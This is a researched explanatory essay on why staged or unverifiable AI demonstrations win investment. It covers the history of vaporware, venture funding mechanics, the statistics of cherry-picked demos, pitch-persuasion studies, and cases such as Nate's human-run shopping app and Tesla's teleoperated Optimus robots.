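# Why unverifiable AI demonstrations attract large investments

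## What is a vaporware AI demo?

Vaporware is a product that a company presents as finished or nearly ready, but that arrives very late, much reduced or never. A vaporware AI demo shows an AI product of this kind, such as an assistant that books a flight or a robot that folds laundry. The audience sees the task done but usually can't tell whether the software did it unaided, how many earlier attempts failed, or what would happen with a task that nobody had prepared.

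Companies hold these demonstrations in two settings. In a closed-door demo, a company presents to selected viewers, usually under a confidentiality agreement, and outsiders cannot examine or repeat the demonstration. A staged showcase is a public event or video in which the presenter controls the tasks, conditions or editing. Investors have put large sums into AI companies after both kinds, which seems odd because professional investors know that presenters choose what to show.

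A demonstration can be identified as vaporware only in hindsight. On the day, an investor may know only that she cannot check what she is watching. The product could be nearly finished, years away, or impossible. Some unverifiable demonstrations turn out to be real, so an investor cannot call one vaporware just because she is unable to verify it.

### Where the word came from

The usual account of the word "vaporware" begins in 1982 with Xenix, Microsoft's version of the Unix operating system. Ann Winblad ran an accounting-software company whose products depended on Xenix, and she asked two Microsoft employees whether the company would continue developing it. One told her it was basically vaporware. Winblad passed the word to Esther Dyson, who printed it in her influential industry newsletter in November 1983. Merriam-Webster's *Vaporware* entry also dates the first known use to 1983.

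*Vaporware* (2013), a blog post by a former Xenix engineer, disputes part of this. It says that the two employees worked in marketing and that Microsoft kept developing Xenix until 1987. The engineer guesses they meant that Microsoft intended to keep its promise but had nobody working on it at that moment, because there were eight engineers and hundreds of promises. The feature Winblad probably wanted was finished about a year later, so if the guess is right, the first thing called vaporware was eventually built. However, the engineer wasn't in the room and had helped build the product.

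Time magazine defined vaporware as "a product that is marketed before it exists". Such a product may still ship, as Windows, the most famous early example, eventually did. Microsoft announced four release dates for Windows, starting with April 1984, and missed all of them before releasing it in late 1985, as Time's *Computers* recounted the following year.

Ovation was an office program that a start-up of the same name showed at trade shows in 1983, to great acclaim, and never shipped. Several software veterans remembered it on a panel recorded by the Computer History Museum (2004). One had asked a developer at the company's booth how the parts of the program fitted together. The developer replied that visitors were seeing "just sort of like mock up slides" and that the team hadn't designed the integration yet. Another panellist thought he remembered a wire running to a minicomputer behind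 a curtain, which would mean that a bigger machine was running the demo. He was unsure, and he was speaking two decades later to a laughing audience, so the wire may be folklore. A third recalled that the trade weekly InfoWorld had made Ovation its product of the year. The company had raised several million dollars by then, and it was bankrupt by the end of 1984.

By the 1990s, "vaporware" had both a mild and a pejorative sense. *Beware of Vaporware* (Prentice and Langmore, 1994), a law review article on what high-tech companies risk when they hype products, defines the mild sense as any product that isn't available yet. In the pejorative sense, it is a product that probably won't arrive on time or have the promised features when it does. As a rough guide to the odds, the article reports that more than 130 companies announced notebook computers at the 1990 Comdex trade show and fewer than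 50 delivered one.

### From working prototype to false statement

Demonstrations differ a great deal in how much stands behind them. A rough scale, starting from the most solid:

- A working prototype, which viewers can try for themselves on tasks of their own. Software companies of the mid-1980s gave out or promised thousands of evaluation copies to corporate customers, according to the Computer History Museum panel.
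- A rehearsed live demo, in which the product really runs but the presenter picks the task. In 2008 the founder of Posterous, a blogging start-up, stood before a room of investors and turned an email into a blog post.
- A concept video, which shows what a product would be like if somebody built it. The nearest thing in Prentice and Langmore is a still picture: John Sculley, then head of Apple, on the cover of Fortune with a moulded plastic prop of a product that did not yet exist.
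- A demo secretly run by people. US authorities allege that engineers at Nate, a shopping app that claimed to complete purchases by AI, processed orders by hand while investors watched.
- A false statement of fact. PGI Global sold memberships on the strength of an AI trading platform, and there was no platform.

The last two examples come from Rezan Bilge Nisli, writing for the Berkeley Technology Law Journal. Both are AI washing, which means claiming that a product uses AI when it doesn't, or that it relies on AI more than it does. The Nate account rests on charges against the founder, whereas a court sentenced PGI Global's founder to 20 years in prison in February 2026.

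The scale is rough because it combines two questions, how much of the product works and whether viewers come away with an accurate belief about that. The answers often don't match. A concept video labeled "concept" shows nothing that works but deceives nobody, while a flawless live demo of real software can accompany a lie about how many customers use it. Human control isn't deceptive either if the company announces it. For example, a robot that a person steers from a distance, in full view of the audience, is an honest display of teleoperation. The Nate allegations are serious because they involve secrecy and a claim to investors that the app automated between 93% and 97% of purchases.

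So a company can be far down the list without having lied. The Ovation developer, for example, stood next to a demonstration with hardly any product behind it, and when a visitor asked how it worked, he told him. His answer does not show whether the company was as open with its investors. AST Research, one of the notebook makers at Comdex in 1990, announced a machine for under $4,000 without having even a working model. Prentice and Langmore report that many customers held off buying and waited for it, and that it reached the market in early 1991. On the day of the announcement, AST looked no better than the dozens of companies that never delivered.

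Companies also have decent reasons to announce products early. Software makers need to know which machines to write for, and corporate customers need to budget. Prentice and Langmore list both reasons, along with the less decent one that buyers who are waiting for your product don't buy your competitor's. The former Xenix engineer considers an early announcement legitimate if the company is working on the product, means to start once it has people free, or means to build it only if enough customers ask, "as long as the customer knows which is in play". The engineer objects to companies pretending they intend to build a product when they don't.

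That test is clear but hard to apply from outside, because it's hard to tell what a company intends from what it hopes. Physics World's *Vapourware and unobtanium* describes sales staff who know that the product isn't ready, feel sure it will be, and talk as though the remaining problems were already solved. Some of them turn out to be right. The law deals with this difficulty by looking for specific false statements. An essay from Cambridge University Press on the prosecutions of Elizabeth Holmes and Trevor Milton notes the worry that criminal liability will punish people for trying to innovate. Because failing to build a product isn't the offence, prosecutors answer this worry with evidence that the defendants lied about the product to lure investors.

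Funding a research team that has no product falls outside the scale. Some AI companies, which the trade calls neolabs, raise money for research before they have a product or meaningful revenue. If the founders say they have an idea and want to find out whether it works, investors know they are buying a chance. They may badly overpay for it, but it becomes vaporware only if the company presents a product as existing or close. Backing people ahead of products is not unusual for investors. *How Do Venture Capitalists Make Decisions?* (Gompers, Gornall and colleagues, 2016) surveyed 885 venture capitalists, who rated the management team as more important than the product or technology.

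### How a startup raises money

Most of the investment comes from venture funds, which pool money from institutions and wealthy individuals. A venture capital firm invests this money in young companies in return for part ownership. According to the US securities regulator, the SEC (2024), such funds typically last at least ten years, with the money locked in until somebody buys the company or it lists on a stock exchange. An investor who misjudged a demonstration may therefore not find out for a long time.

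Companies raise this money in rounds, usually starting with a seed round, followed by Series A, Series B and so on. By convention, a Series A company has some customers and a proof of concept, and a Series B company is expanding, though many AI companies have raised far more than their stage would suggest.

Each round normally has a lead investor. Holloway, a publisher of business guides, defines the lead as the first investor to commit, who agrees to set the terms for everyone else. These terms include the price. The lead also makes the largest investment and usually takes a board seat. The other investors then "follow on" to fill out the round and tend to accept the lead's terms, as The Open University's *The Role of the Lead Investor* explains.

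The price takes the form of a valuation, and there are two of them. The pre-money valuation is what the investors and the company agree the company is worth before the new money goes in. The post-money valuation is that figure plus the new money. Suppose investors put in $20 million at a pre-money valuation of $80 million:

post-money valuation = $80 million + $20 million = $100 million

investors' share = $20 million ÷ $100 million = 20%

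If a few investors put $20 million into a company at a pre-money valuation of $80 million, they get a fifth of it. If the $80 million were the post-money valuation, they would get a quarter. The $100 million headline figure comes from multiplying the $20 million paid for a fifth of the company by five, and nobody has actually paid that amount. Because only a few people agreed on the price, the valuation's accuracy depends on how much they knew.

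Before committing money, investors check a company in a process called due diligence. The SEC's short glossary entry describes this as a review of legal and financial disclosures, in which investors may work through a standard checklist, ask for access to information and question the managers. The entry doesn't include testing the technology. That doesn't show that investors skip such tests, but an investor could carefully do everything the entry describes without ever giving the product a task of her own.

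Companies with a strong negotiating position may also restrict what investors can ask for or how long they can spend on checks, according to Chambers' *Venture Capital 2025* (2025), a guide to legal practice. In the United States, it typically takes two to four weeks to get from first drafts to signed documents once the main terms are agreed. In the contract, the company makes formal statements about itself and must list any exceptions. If a statement proves false, investors have grounds for a claim, but only after they have invested. Nisli points out that the SEC does not routinely review the materials that private companies use to raise money from wealthy and professional investors.

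### A hypothesis about demonstrations and prices

Together, these points suggest that a company wins its first investor with a demonstration, and that other investors then treat the price the first one paid as a signal of quality and do less checking of their own. Trusting a company because reputable investors have backed it, instead of checking it oneself, is called proxy due diligence.

If this is how it works, one afternoon's demonstration could support several rounds of funding without anyone lying or being especially careless. A lead investor with six followers looks like seven separate judgements that the technology is good, but there may have been only one.

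This is a hypothesis, and each part of it could be wrong, including the claim that demonstrations win investors. The venture capitalist Tomasz Tunguz (2018) gives an example of this in *The Disappearance of the Fundraising Demo*. He watched the Posterous demonstration in 2008, and his firm liked the product's simplicity and led the company's Series A soon afterwards. But by 2018, most of the founders he met showed him growth figures and never showed him their product. Demonstrations therefore can't be essential to raising money, and they probably matter most for companies that have no customers yet. Gompers and colleagues also found that investors care most about the team. If the lead investor would have backed the founders anyway, the demonstration made no difference.

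Some people in the trade support the claim about price. The venture firm CRV tells founders that a lead's large commitment "signals serious conviction to other potential investors". But a firm that leads rounds has an interest in saying so, and an investor can believe in a company's prospects without believing in its technology. A high price may just mean that several funds wanted the same deal.

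The claim that the signal replaces checking is the hardest to establish. According to Holloway's *The Lead Investor*, the lead often coordinates due diligence for the whole group. This is reasonable if the lead has tested the product properly, since it would be wasteful for six followers to repeat the work. It is a problem if the lead relied mainly on the demonstration and the followers don't know it.

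Nate partly fits the hypothesis. According to the authorities, it raised more than $42 million in its seed and Series A rounds, then failed to close its next round after a news report in June 2022 exposed its reliance on human workers. But if engineers were filling the orders during the demonstrations, Nate was actively concealing this from investors, and a later investor who checked more carefully might not have caught it. To tell whether later investors relied on the reputation of earlier ones or were simply deceived, we would need to know what they asked to see, and whether they would have asked for more if no well-known investor had gone first.

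## How much does a demonstration prove, and why does it persuade beyond that?

A successful demonstration proves that a product did one thing once, under conditions the company arranged. Investors want to know how often it will work for customers, on tasks that nobody prepared. Simple arithmetic shows how large the gap between the two is, and how much it depends on who controlled the task.

### Picking the best take

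Suppose a robot folds a shirt correctly 30% of the time. Few people would buy it. But if the company films ten attempts, the chance that at least one comes out right is

1 − 0.7¹⁰ ≈ 97%

and the company only needs one. Even a robot that succeeds 5% of the time has a 40% chance of producing a good take in ten attempts, and a 92% chance in fifty. An excellent robot would produce a good take too, so the finished clip is almost as likely to come from a bad robot as from a good one. A viewer who doesn't know how many attempts there were has learned mainly that the success rate isn't zero.

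If no machine has ever done the task before, a single genuine success is worth knowing about, and an investor might reasonably bet that engineers can raise the success rate from 1% to 90%. She would be betting on research, though, and would learn very little from the clip about how long that research will take.

A live demonstration removes this kind of selection, since a robot that works 30% of the time would fail on stage seven times in ten. However, the company can still select the task. "30% of the time" might mean that the robot has a three-in-ten chance with any shirt, or that it folds three kinds of shirt perfectly and can't fold the other seven. In the second case, the engineers find out in rehearsal which three kinds work and bring one of those, and the live demo succeeds every time. Similarly, uncut footage rules out hidden failures during filming, but it doesn't show whether there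 are other shirts the robot can't fold.

A company with a good robot can prove much more by reporting every attempt. A robot that succeeds on 30% of shirts would fold ten out of ten only about six times in a million, so a record of ten straight successes would be strong evidence that the robot is better than that, if viewers believe the record is complete and the shirts were a fair sample.

### Why short tasks flatter

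Many products have to get a whole series of steps right. An assistant that books a trip must search, compare, fill in forms and pay. Suppose it gets each step right 95% of the time, and that one wrong step ruins the booking. It will then finish a five-step job 77% of the time, which makes for a decent demo. Over twenty steps the figure is

0.95²⁰ ≈ 36%

and over fifty steps it is about 8%. To finish the twenty-step job 95% of the time, the assistant would need to get each step right about 99.7% of the time. An investor who has watched a flawless five-step booking might think that only polishing remains, when in fact the error rate per step has to fall by a factor of almost twenty.

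The calculation assumes that errors are independent and that the assistant never recovers from one, and neither is quite true of real software. An assistant that notices and repairs half its mistakes would finish the twenty-step job about 60% of the time. And if most failures happen on the payment page, fixing that page would prevent most of them. The 36% therefore illustrates how quickly small errors add up, but an investor would need the actual failure records to know how badly this affects a given product.

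A longer job is therefore a better test, but only if the company can't keep retrying until it succeeds. An assistant that completes a twenty-step job 36% of the time has a 99% chance of completing it at least once in ten attempts.

### What a success should do to an investor's belief

Bayes' rule is the standard way to calculate how far a piece of evidence should change a belief. It requires three numbers: how likely the investor thought it was before the test that the product is real, how often a real product would pass the test, and how often a sham would pass it. A "real" product is one that does the job on tasks nobody has prepared, and a "sham" is one that doesn't, even if nobody has lied about it.

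belief after a success = (p × r) ÷ (p × r + (1 − p) × s)

Here p is the earlier belief, r is the chance that a real product passes and s is the chance that a sham passes.

Suppose an investor thinks there is a 20% chance that a company's AI product is real, and then watches it attempt a task the company chose. A real product would pass 95% of the time, and a sham would pass 90% of the time because the company has tuned it for that task. Out of 100 such companies, 20 would have real products, and 19 of those would pass. The other 80 would have shams, and 72 of those would pass. Only 19 of the 91 successful demonstrations would involve real products, so a success should raise her estimate from 20% to about 21%.

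If she picks the task herself, the sham's preparation is mostly wasted. Suppose the sham now passes 20% of the time, while the real product still passes 95%. Then 19 real products and 16 shams pass, and her belief should rise to about 54%. The same rule gives the other results in the table, assuming the tests are independent.

| What the investor sees | Belief that the product is real |
|---|---|
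| Nothing yet | 20% |
| One success on a presenter-chosen task | 21% |
| Three successes on presenter-chosen tasks | 23% |
| One failure on a presenter-chosen task | 11% |
| One success on a viewer-chosen task | 54% |
| Two successes on viewer-chosen tasks | 85% |
| Three successes on viewer-chosen tasks | 96% |
| One failure on a viewer-chosen task | 1.5% |

About 29 successes on tasks chosen by the presenter would raise the investor's belief as much as one success on a task she chose herself. A failure on one of the presenter's tasks would halve her belief, while a success would barely change it, so companies that cancel a risky live demo are acting sensibly, at least from their own point of view.

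All these inputs are invented, and another investor would choose different ones. The results depend mainly on the ratio of r to s. If a real product and a sham are about equally likely to pass, the investor learns almost nothing from a success, whatever her initial estimate. If admiration for the founder had made her 60% confident that the product was real, a success in the presenter-chosen demo would raise that to 61%.

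This is also why an impressive result is weaker evidence than it seems. Suppose the company attempts something much harder, which a real product would manage 60% of the time and a carefully prepared sham 55%. After a success, the investor should still put the chance that the product is real at only about 21%. Difficulty only helps if the result is harder to fake than to achieve. For example, if a program prints a correct proof of an unsolved theorem, a mathematician can check the proof, and it hardly matters who picked the theorem. But a booked flight or a folded shirt looks the same however the company arranged it, so control over the task matters more in such demonstrations than how good the result looks.

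The jump to 96% depends on the three tasks being independent. If the investor asks for three kinds of restaurant booking, a sham that happens to handle restaurants will pass all three, so she has in effect run one test. Even if three independent tasks succeed, she would need many more trials to measure the failure rate.

Even with only a 21% chance that the product is real, an investor might sensibly put money in if she thinks a real one would make her stake worth twenty times as much. But the bet was nearly as good before she saw the demonstration, so seeing it shouldn't have changed her decision much. If demonstrations do change decisions, either investors think shams are much easier to catch than in this example, or something other than the evidence is persuading them.

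### How delivery moves investors

A demonstration usually has a presenter who talks about the product. Researchers know a fair amount about how presenters affect investors, mainly from studying startup founders' funding pitches.

For *Persuading Investors*, Hu and Ma (2025) collected 1,139 videos that founders had made between 2010 and 2019 to apply to five American accelerators, including Y Combinator and Techstars. An accelerator takes in very young companies and invests a small standard sum in each, in this case between $20,000 and $150,000. Because the sum is fixed, the accelerator decides only whether to invest. The median length of the videos was 68 seconds.

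Software scored the founders' faces for emotion ten times a second, their voices for mood and excitement, and their words for qualities such as positivity and warmth. Hu and Ma combined these scores into one number, the Pitch Factor, which they interpret as overall positivity, passion and warmth. Two of the voice measures dominate it, while smiling and warm words count for little, so it may be closer to measuring how lively and cheerful the founders sound. When human raters compared pairs of videos, they agreed with the software's ranking almost 90% of the time.

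Livelier founders got funding more often. The accelerators accepted 8.5% of applicants overall, and a Pitch Factor one standard deviation higher was associated with an acceptance rate 3 percentage points higher. The accelerators funded 12.3% of teams in the top fifth of pitches, about twice the 6.1% in the bottom fifth, but they still turned down about seven in eight of the liveliest teams. Teams that used more words about their own ability did worse, which surprised the researchers.

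Hu and Ma tested whether lively founders run better companies, which would justify investors in favouring them. When they accounted for the founders' education, earlier start-ups and seniority in previous jobs, the effect fell only from 3.0 to 2.6 points. They also looked at companies that had received early investment by 2017. Those with livelier pitches had fewer employees by July 2019. For each standard deviation of liveliness, they were also about 9 points less likely to have raised more venture money and 4 points less likely to still have a working website.

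Hu and Ma think investors set a lower bar for enthusiastic founders. They don't conclude that enthusiasm ruins companies. If an accelerator accepts a middling business from a lively speaker but demands an excellent one from a dull speaker, the dull speakers it accepts will have better businesses on average, and those businesses will do better later.

I would be more confident of this if the sample were larger and older.

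The later results come from between 132 and 174 companies, few of which were old enough to have been sold or listed on a stock market. Venture funds make much of their money from a few huge successes, so favouring lively founders could still be profitable if those founders produce more of them. Hu and Ma looked for this among the top tenth of companies by funding or employment and found a relationship that was either negative or too noisy to interpret.

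Hu and Ma also ran an experiment to learn how investors were thinking. Their subjects were 102 master's students at Yale who had taken a course in entrepreneurial finance. Each student watched ten pitches, decided which companies to back and estimated each one's chance of survival, earning course credit for good picks and accurate estimates. They backed livelier founders more often and also expected those founders' companies to survive more often. The students' estimates rose by about 2 percentage points for each standard deviation of liveliness, and the average estimate was 31%. The companies' actual records showed the opposite. Hu and Ma calculate that mistaken beliefs account for 82% of the bias and liking for livelier founders accounts for the other 18%.

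The 82% figure is less reliable than it looks because it counts as error the whole gap between what the students expected and what happened, and most of that gap comes from how badly the livelier companies did. If liveliness had made no difference to survival, the same formula would put mistaken beliefs at about 40% and liking at about 60%. Either way, the students became more optimistic about the companies. This matters because an investor can discount her enjoyment of a presentation, but if it changes her forecast, she thinks she has learned something. According to UBC Sauder, his business school, Hu advises investors to rely more on hard data.

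Across twelve studies, management researcher Chia-Jung Tsay compared people's responses to pitches presented as silent video, sound alone or a transcript. A silent video gives viewers little basis for judging the business, yet Wisconsin School of Business' *Entrepreneurs Need Stage Presence* reports that the visual performance influenced investors more than the content of the pitch did. Tsay is fairly charitable to the investors, suggesting that the way founders carry themselves may reflect how prepared and committed they are. Hu and Ma's data on later performance only partly count against that interpretation, because their measure is based mostly on voices, while Tsay's result concerns what people saw.

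Investors also respond to some things that have nothing to do with preparation. In three American pitch competitions and two experiments, *Investors Prefer Entrepreneurial Ventures Pitched by Attractive Men* found that investors preferred pitches by men, particularly good-looking men, even when the content was identical. Hu and Ma found that better-looking founders got funding more often, and that liveliness mattered about nine times as much for all-female teams as for all-male ones.

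Wesemann Lekkas, Antretter and colleagues argue in *Appearing Authentic* (2025) that casual dress makes founders seem authentic, and that investors who find a founder authentic pay less attention to weaknesses they learn about later. Their evidence comes from 774 pitches on the television show Shark Tank, 101 deals by a European group of angel investors (wealthy people who invest their own money) and an experiment with 714 people who had investment experience. On Shark Tank, casually dressed founders raised more money. Investors also used more words such as "real" and "honest" when discussing them, which was how the researchers measured authenticity. The angel deals showed the same pattern.

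But founders choose their own clothes, and the casually dressed ones on Shark Tank also tended to have higher sales. The researchers adjusted for sales, but there may be other differences they couldn't see. The experiment avoids this problem by showing participants a photograph of the same man in either a T-shirt and jeans or a suit and tie before they read about his company. They rated him slightly more authentic in the T-shirt but rated the investment slightly higher when he wore the suit. Both differences were small enough that chance could easily have produced them in a sample of this size. Wesemann Lekkas and colleagues report much greater statistical certainty, but their calculation sorts participants into only four national groups, too few for that method to be reliable. So the study gives little reason to think that wearing a T-shirt attracts investment.

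The researchers' suggestion that investors read the business data before they meet the founder may be more useful. On Shark Tank, previous experience founding a company raised the investment by about 15% for founders who came across as inauthentic, but by only 5% for those of average authenticity. The researchers think that investors who form a good impression early stop looking for reasons to say no. If the same thing happens with products, an investor who watches a demonstration before asking about failure rates may give the answers too little weight. This is a guess, because nobody in the study watched a product demonstration under controlled conditions.

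*Content vs Design in Startup Pitch Decks* (2025) found that well-designed slides improved investors' first reactions, but only the quality of the substance made them more likely to invest. This fits with Hu and Ma's results if presentation matters most when investors have little else to go on, as when they decide on a small standard cheque after a one-minute video. In that case, a polished demo would win a company a second meeting, and the outcome of that meeting would depend on what the investor asked for.

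Having plenty of other information doesn't seem to solve the problem entirely. *Do Visuals Crowd Out Attention to Text?* analysed more than a million slide pages from the earnings calls of large American public companies, which publish their accounts. Visuals drew investors' attention away from the slides' text, even though its tone was associated with later share returns. A hypothetical investor who traded on the neglected text would have beaten the market by roughly 14.6% a year.

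These findings may not apply to a billion-dollar AI round. The accelerators in Hu and Ma's study risked at most $150,000 on a company and had good reason to decide quickly. A fund investing a thousand times as much can afford to hire engineers to test the product, and has more to lose if it doesn't. The pitch studies are also about the speaker. They make it plausible that a confident presenter adds to the effect of a demonstration, but they can't show how much of the effect comes from the presenter and how much from seeing the product work.

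### Experiments on the prototype itself

A few researchers have varied the product instead of the person, mostly in crowdfunding, where people pay for a product before a company has finished making it. Wessel, Thies and Benlian studied how support changes with a prototype's "fidelity", meaning how closely it resembles the final product, in *The Role of Prototype Fidelity in Technology Crowdfunding* (2022). Copenhagen Business School's *When should tech entrepreneurs showcase their product prototypes?* (2022) says that their three studies let them examine cause and effect, which is difficult with ordinary campaign data because better companies tend to have better prototypes.

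Support from backers rose with a prototype's fidelity to the finished product up to a point, and then fell. A crude prototype makes people doubt that the company can deliver, but Wessel and colleagues argue that a nearly finished one leaves backers with nothing to contribute, and many of them want a say in the design.

SocietyByte's *How prototypes influence the success of technology crowdfunding* (2022), a summary by the researchers, explains that digital products don't suffer the same drop, because a company can keep changing software after delivering it. Backers forgave an amateurish presentation of an early prototype, but a polished prototype needed a polished presentation. These findings suggest that an AI company that wants to appear close to launch would benefit from spending money on both the prototype and its presentation.

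The drop at high fidelity might not apply to venture investors, because they can get a say in the product through a board seat, but the doubts about a crude prototype probably do.

In *The Pervasive Role of Campaign and Product-Related Uncertainties in Inhibiting Crowdfunding Success*, Hopp, Rose and Kaminski (2022) showed 128 students at a German university a campaign for earphones, adapted from a real one on Kickstarter. The product was always the same, but some students read that it was at an early stage of development and others that it was ready for the market. The descriptions also varied in how innovative they made the earphones seem. Students felt more uncertain and were less willing to contribute when the earphones were described as early-stage or more innovative.

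The experiment compared only two stages, so it couldn't detect a rise followed by a fall, and its result doesn't necessarily contradict the finding that moderately finished prototypes do best. A sentence about readiness changed how willing the students were to pay for the earphones, even though they never tried them and had no way to check the claim. Such claims are often too optimistic. Hopp and colleagues cite earlier research by Mollick, who found that more than 75% of successfully funded Kickstarter projects delivered late.

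None of these experiments varied who chose the task, although by the arithmetic above that should matter more than anything else about a demonstration. A researcher could easily test this by showing investors the same recording of a product completing a task, telling half of them that the company picked the task and the other half that an outsider did, and asking what they would pay for a share of the company. Investors who reason well would offer far more if told that an outsider picked it. If the two groups offered about the same, they would be judging the performance while ignoring who chose the task, which largely determines how much the performance proves.

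## How are AI demonstrations staged?

The mildest way to stage a demonstration is to choose a task the product can already do. Reporters and prosecutors have described AI companies going further. Some allegedly had people secretly do the product's work. Others steered robots from another room, edited a video to make software look faster than it was, showed a feature that wasn't ready, or described a small trial as routine use.

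AI demonstrations are easier to stage than those of most other products, partly because AI outputs vary. A presenter can film only the good outputs without faking anything, and can attribute a live failure to bad luck. Viewers also can't see how the work is done. A completed order form looks the same whether a program or a person filled it in.

AI demonstrations can be staged probably mainly because AI companies try to automate things people already do. A person typing on another continent can stand in for the product, and viewers will mistake the delay for processing time. This only works for tasks a person could do as quickly and as well as the product appears to, which rules out writing a 300-page report in a minute.

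### People behind the app

Nate's shopping app offered to finish a purchase on any retailer's website with a single tap. For a pair of trainers, the app was supposed to pick the size, enter the address and card details and confirm the order. Nate charged $1 per purchase, according to The Information, the news site that exposed the company in 2022. The founder, Albert Saniger, told investors that AI did the work.

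The SEC's *Complaint* (2025) gives the fullest account of what happened behind the app, though no court had tested its allegations when it was filed. It alleges that contractors, mostly in the Philippines, completed virtually every order by hand during the seed round. Before one venture fund invested, Saniger arranged for a fund employee to buy something through the app. The purchase went through, and the employee then asked how often a human had to get involved.

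Saniger replied in February 2020 that the success rate ranged from 93% to 97%, and was above 99% on the sites his target customers used most. He attached conditions to the lower figure, such as looking at "the automation piece only" and assuming that Nate's users represented the whole world. The SEC argues that his answer still implied most purchases needed no human. The fund invested $4 million about five weeks later. A few days before that, a second fund had invested the same amount after Saniger allegedly told it that an average order took ten seconds.

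The employee had tried the product and asked about its failure rate, but if the SEC is right, neither step helped. Letting the viewer choose the task normally exposes a staged demonstration, but a contractor can buy jeans as easily as a kettle. If hidden workers succeed as often as real software would, an investor learns nothing about the software from test purchases, however many she makes.

Hidden workers are slow, though. The Information reported that they sometimes placed customers' orders hours after the customers had pressed the button. According to the SEC, Saniger spared investors this delay by keeping engineers on standby during demonstrations and giving them a "VIP" list of investors' email addresses, so that workers could complete those orders promptly. Gizmodo's *CEO Faces Fraud Charge After AI Shopping App Allegedly Found Using Humans* quotes an example from the 2022 exposé.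 When Paul Hudson of the investment firm Glade Brook ordered a pair of Levi's, Saniger alerted colleagues on Slack that the order needed processing right away. Hudson might have learned more by ordering under a name the company didn't recognise.

Most of Nate's staff allegedly didn't know its automation rate. The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York alleges in *Tech CEO Charged In Artificial Intelligence Investment Fraud Scheme* that Saniger, the CEO, restricted access to an internal dashboard showing the rate, told employees to keep it secret, and justified this by calling the data a trade secret. Outsiders find this excuse hard to challenge because companies have legitimate trade secrets, but the percentage alone would have given a competitor very little to copy.

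Prosecutors put the true automation rate at "effectively zero percent". The SEC cites a Slack message from June 2021, the month the Series A round closed, in which an employee told Saniger that it was "essentially zero". The Information's sources said that people handled between 60% and 100% of transactions during 2021. These accounts can all be right if the automation came late in the year. The SEC says that Nate began completing a significant share of orders without people that autumn, using bots, which are simpler programs that work only on websites they have been set up for. Saniger had dismissed bots in his seed-round slides because they crash whenever a shop changes its pages.

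Prosecutors say Nate used hundreds of contractors in a call centre in the Philippines. PhilSTAR Life's *Tech CEO charged with fraud* (2025) quotes the indictment as saying that Saniger had an employee set up a second call centre in Romania after a natural disaster in the Philippines left a backlog of purchases in October 2021. Investors had reason to care about this labour even if every parcel arrived. They pay high prices for software companies because an extra order costs almost nothing to process, whereas each of Nate's orders took up a worker's time for a $1 fee.

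According to the SEC, Nate raised about $34 million in its Series A round, on top of two seed investments of $4 million each. That $34 million included another $5.4 million from the fund whose employee had tested the app. Saniger also sold $3 million of his own shares to one of the investors. Nate announced larger totals at the time. FinTech Futures' *Universal Shopping App nate Raises $38M to Expand Its Online Payment Solutions* reports $38 million for the round, which Renegade Partners led, and $51 million overall.

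After the exposé in June 2022, Saniger allegedly maintained that Nate used people only for payment risk, labelling data, training the software and finishing purchases in certain "edge cases". That account comes from *The First Real Test* (2026), a briefing on the case by the law firm Quinn Emanuel. Nate failed to raise its next funding round and closed in January 2023. The SEC says Nate returned nothing to shareholders.

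Prosecutors charged Saniger in April 2025 with one count of securities fraud and one of wire fraud, each carrying up to 20 years in prison, and the SEC brought a parallel civil case. MLex's *Former Nate CEO pleads not guilty to US fraud charges* (2025) reported in December that he had pleaded not guilty and that the court had released him on a $250,000 bond that lets him live in Spain. As of June 2026, both cases were at an early stage. The criminal court had set a September deadline for pretrial motions and a status conference for 5 November 2026. Quinn Emanuel calls it the first case over AI claims to proceed towards a trial instead of a settlement, so the allegations may eventually be tested in court.

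Saniger's idea wasn't absurd. Gizmodo notes that Amazon, OpenAI and Google have since introduced agents that try to shop for people, although users complained that the early versions were slow and buggy. If Saniger had told investors that contractors were filling the orders while his engineers worked on the AI, they would have been betting on unproven research, and perhaps making a decent bet. Using people behind an AI product isn't unusual. PhilSTAR Life cites Presto Automation, which sold AI order-taking for drive-through restaurants and had Filipino workers help complete more than 70% of orders.

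### Robots with human operators

On 10 October 2024, Tesla invited guests to a film studio near Los Angeles to see its planned robotaxi. Its humanoid robots, called Optimus, mingled with the guests, and several served drinks, played rock-paper-scissors and chatted. Elon Musk told the crowd that the robots would walk among them, but he didn't mention that employees would help operate the robots.

Guests quickly found out that humans were helping to run the robots, in some cases by asking. In one widely shared clip, a robot's voice tells a guest that a human is assisting it that day and that it isn't yet fully autonomous. In another, the voice is evasive about how much of what the guest sees is AI. Bloomberg reported a few days later that the robots had walked autonomously, while staff remotely oversaw many of their interactions with guests.

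The disclosure was therefore patchy. Guests found out only if they asked the right robot, and people watching the broadcast at home were not told. Nine months earlier, Musk had posted a video of Optimus folding a shirt. Viewers spotted an operator's hand at the edge of the picture, and Musk added that the robot could not yet do this autonomously.

Tesla's shares fell almost 9% the day after the event, taking more than $60 billion off the company's value. Analysts mostly blamed the lack of detail about the robotaxi, the product investors had come to see, rather than the staging. Much of the reporting on the operators came after the shares fell.

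Tesla now builds Optimus robots in quantity, though it's unclear how much they can do. *Tesla ramps Optimus to hundreds a week, but the robots can't generalize* (Lambert, 2026) describes a September report that the company was making several hundred a week, that the robots' hands kept breaking and that the AI could not generalise, meaning that a robot that has learned one job struggles with a slightly different one. Viewers are least likely to notice this weakness when the presenter chooses the task.

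In October 2026, Tesla announced that it had begun producing its Optimus robot at its factory in Fremont, California, on a line designed to make a million a year. *Optimus开始生产，马斯克却给人形机器人降温了* (易, 2026) pointed out that the company gave no figures for output, orders or revenue. Musk said that the robots' AI, mechanical reliability and working life still needed improvement, and that Tesla would not deliver to other companies until around the end of 2027. He also planned to show Optimus, within a month or two, doing tasks nobody had programmed in advance. That could be much better evidence of its abilities than serving drinks, especially if outsiders choose the tasks.

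At Tesla's annual meeting on 3 December, Musk told shareholders to expect a useful Optimus made at scale around the fourth quarter of 2027, according to Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Tesla's 2026 shareholder meeting* (2026). This was close to the earlier date.

1X, a Norwegian-American company, has been much more open about the people who operate its home robot, NEO. When it began taking orders in October 2025, it told customers that a remote operator would guide the robot through chores it hadn't learned. When Joanna Stern of the Wall Street Journal tried NEO, an operator in a virtual-reality headset controlled everything it did. The robot took about five minutes to put three items in a dishwasher. 1X's chief executive, Bernt Børnich, argued that the company needed data from real homes to improve the robot, so early buyers would be paying partly to help train it.

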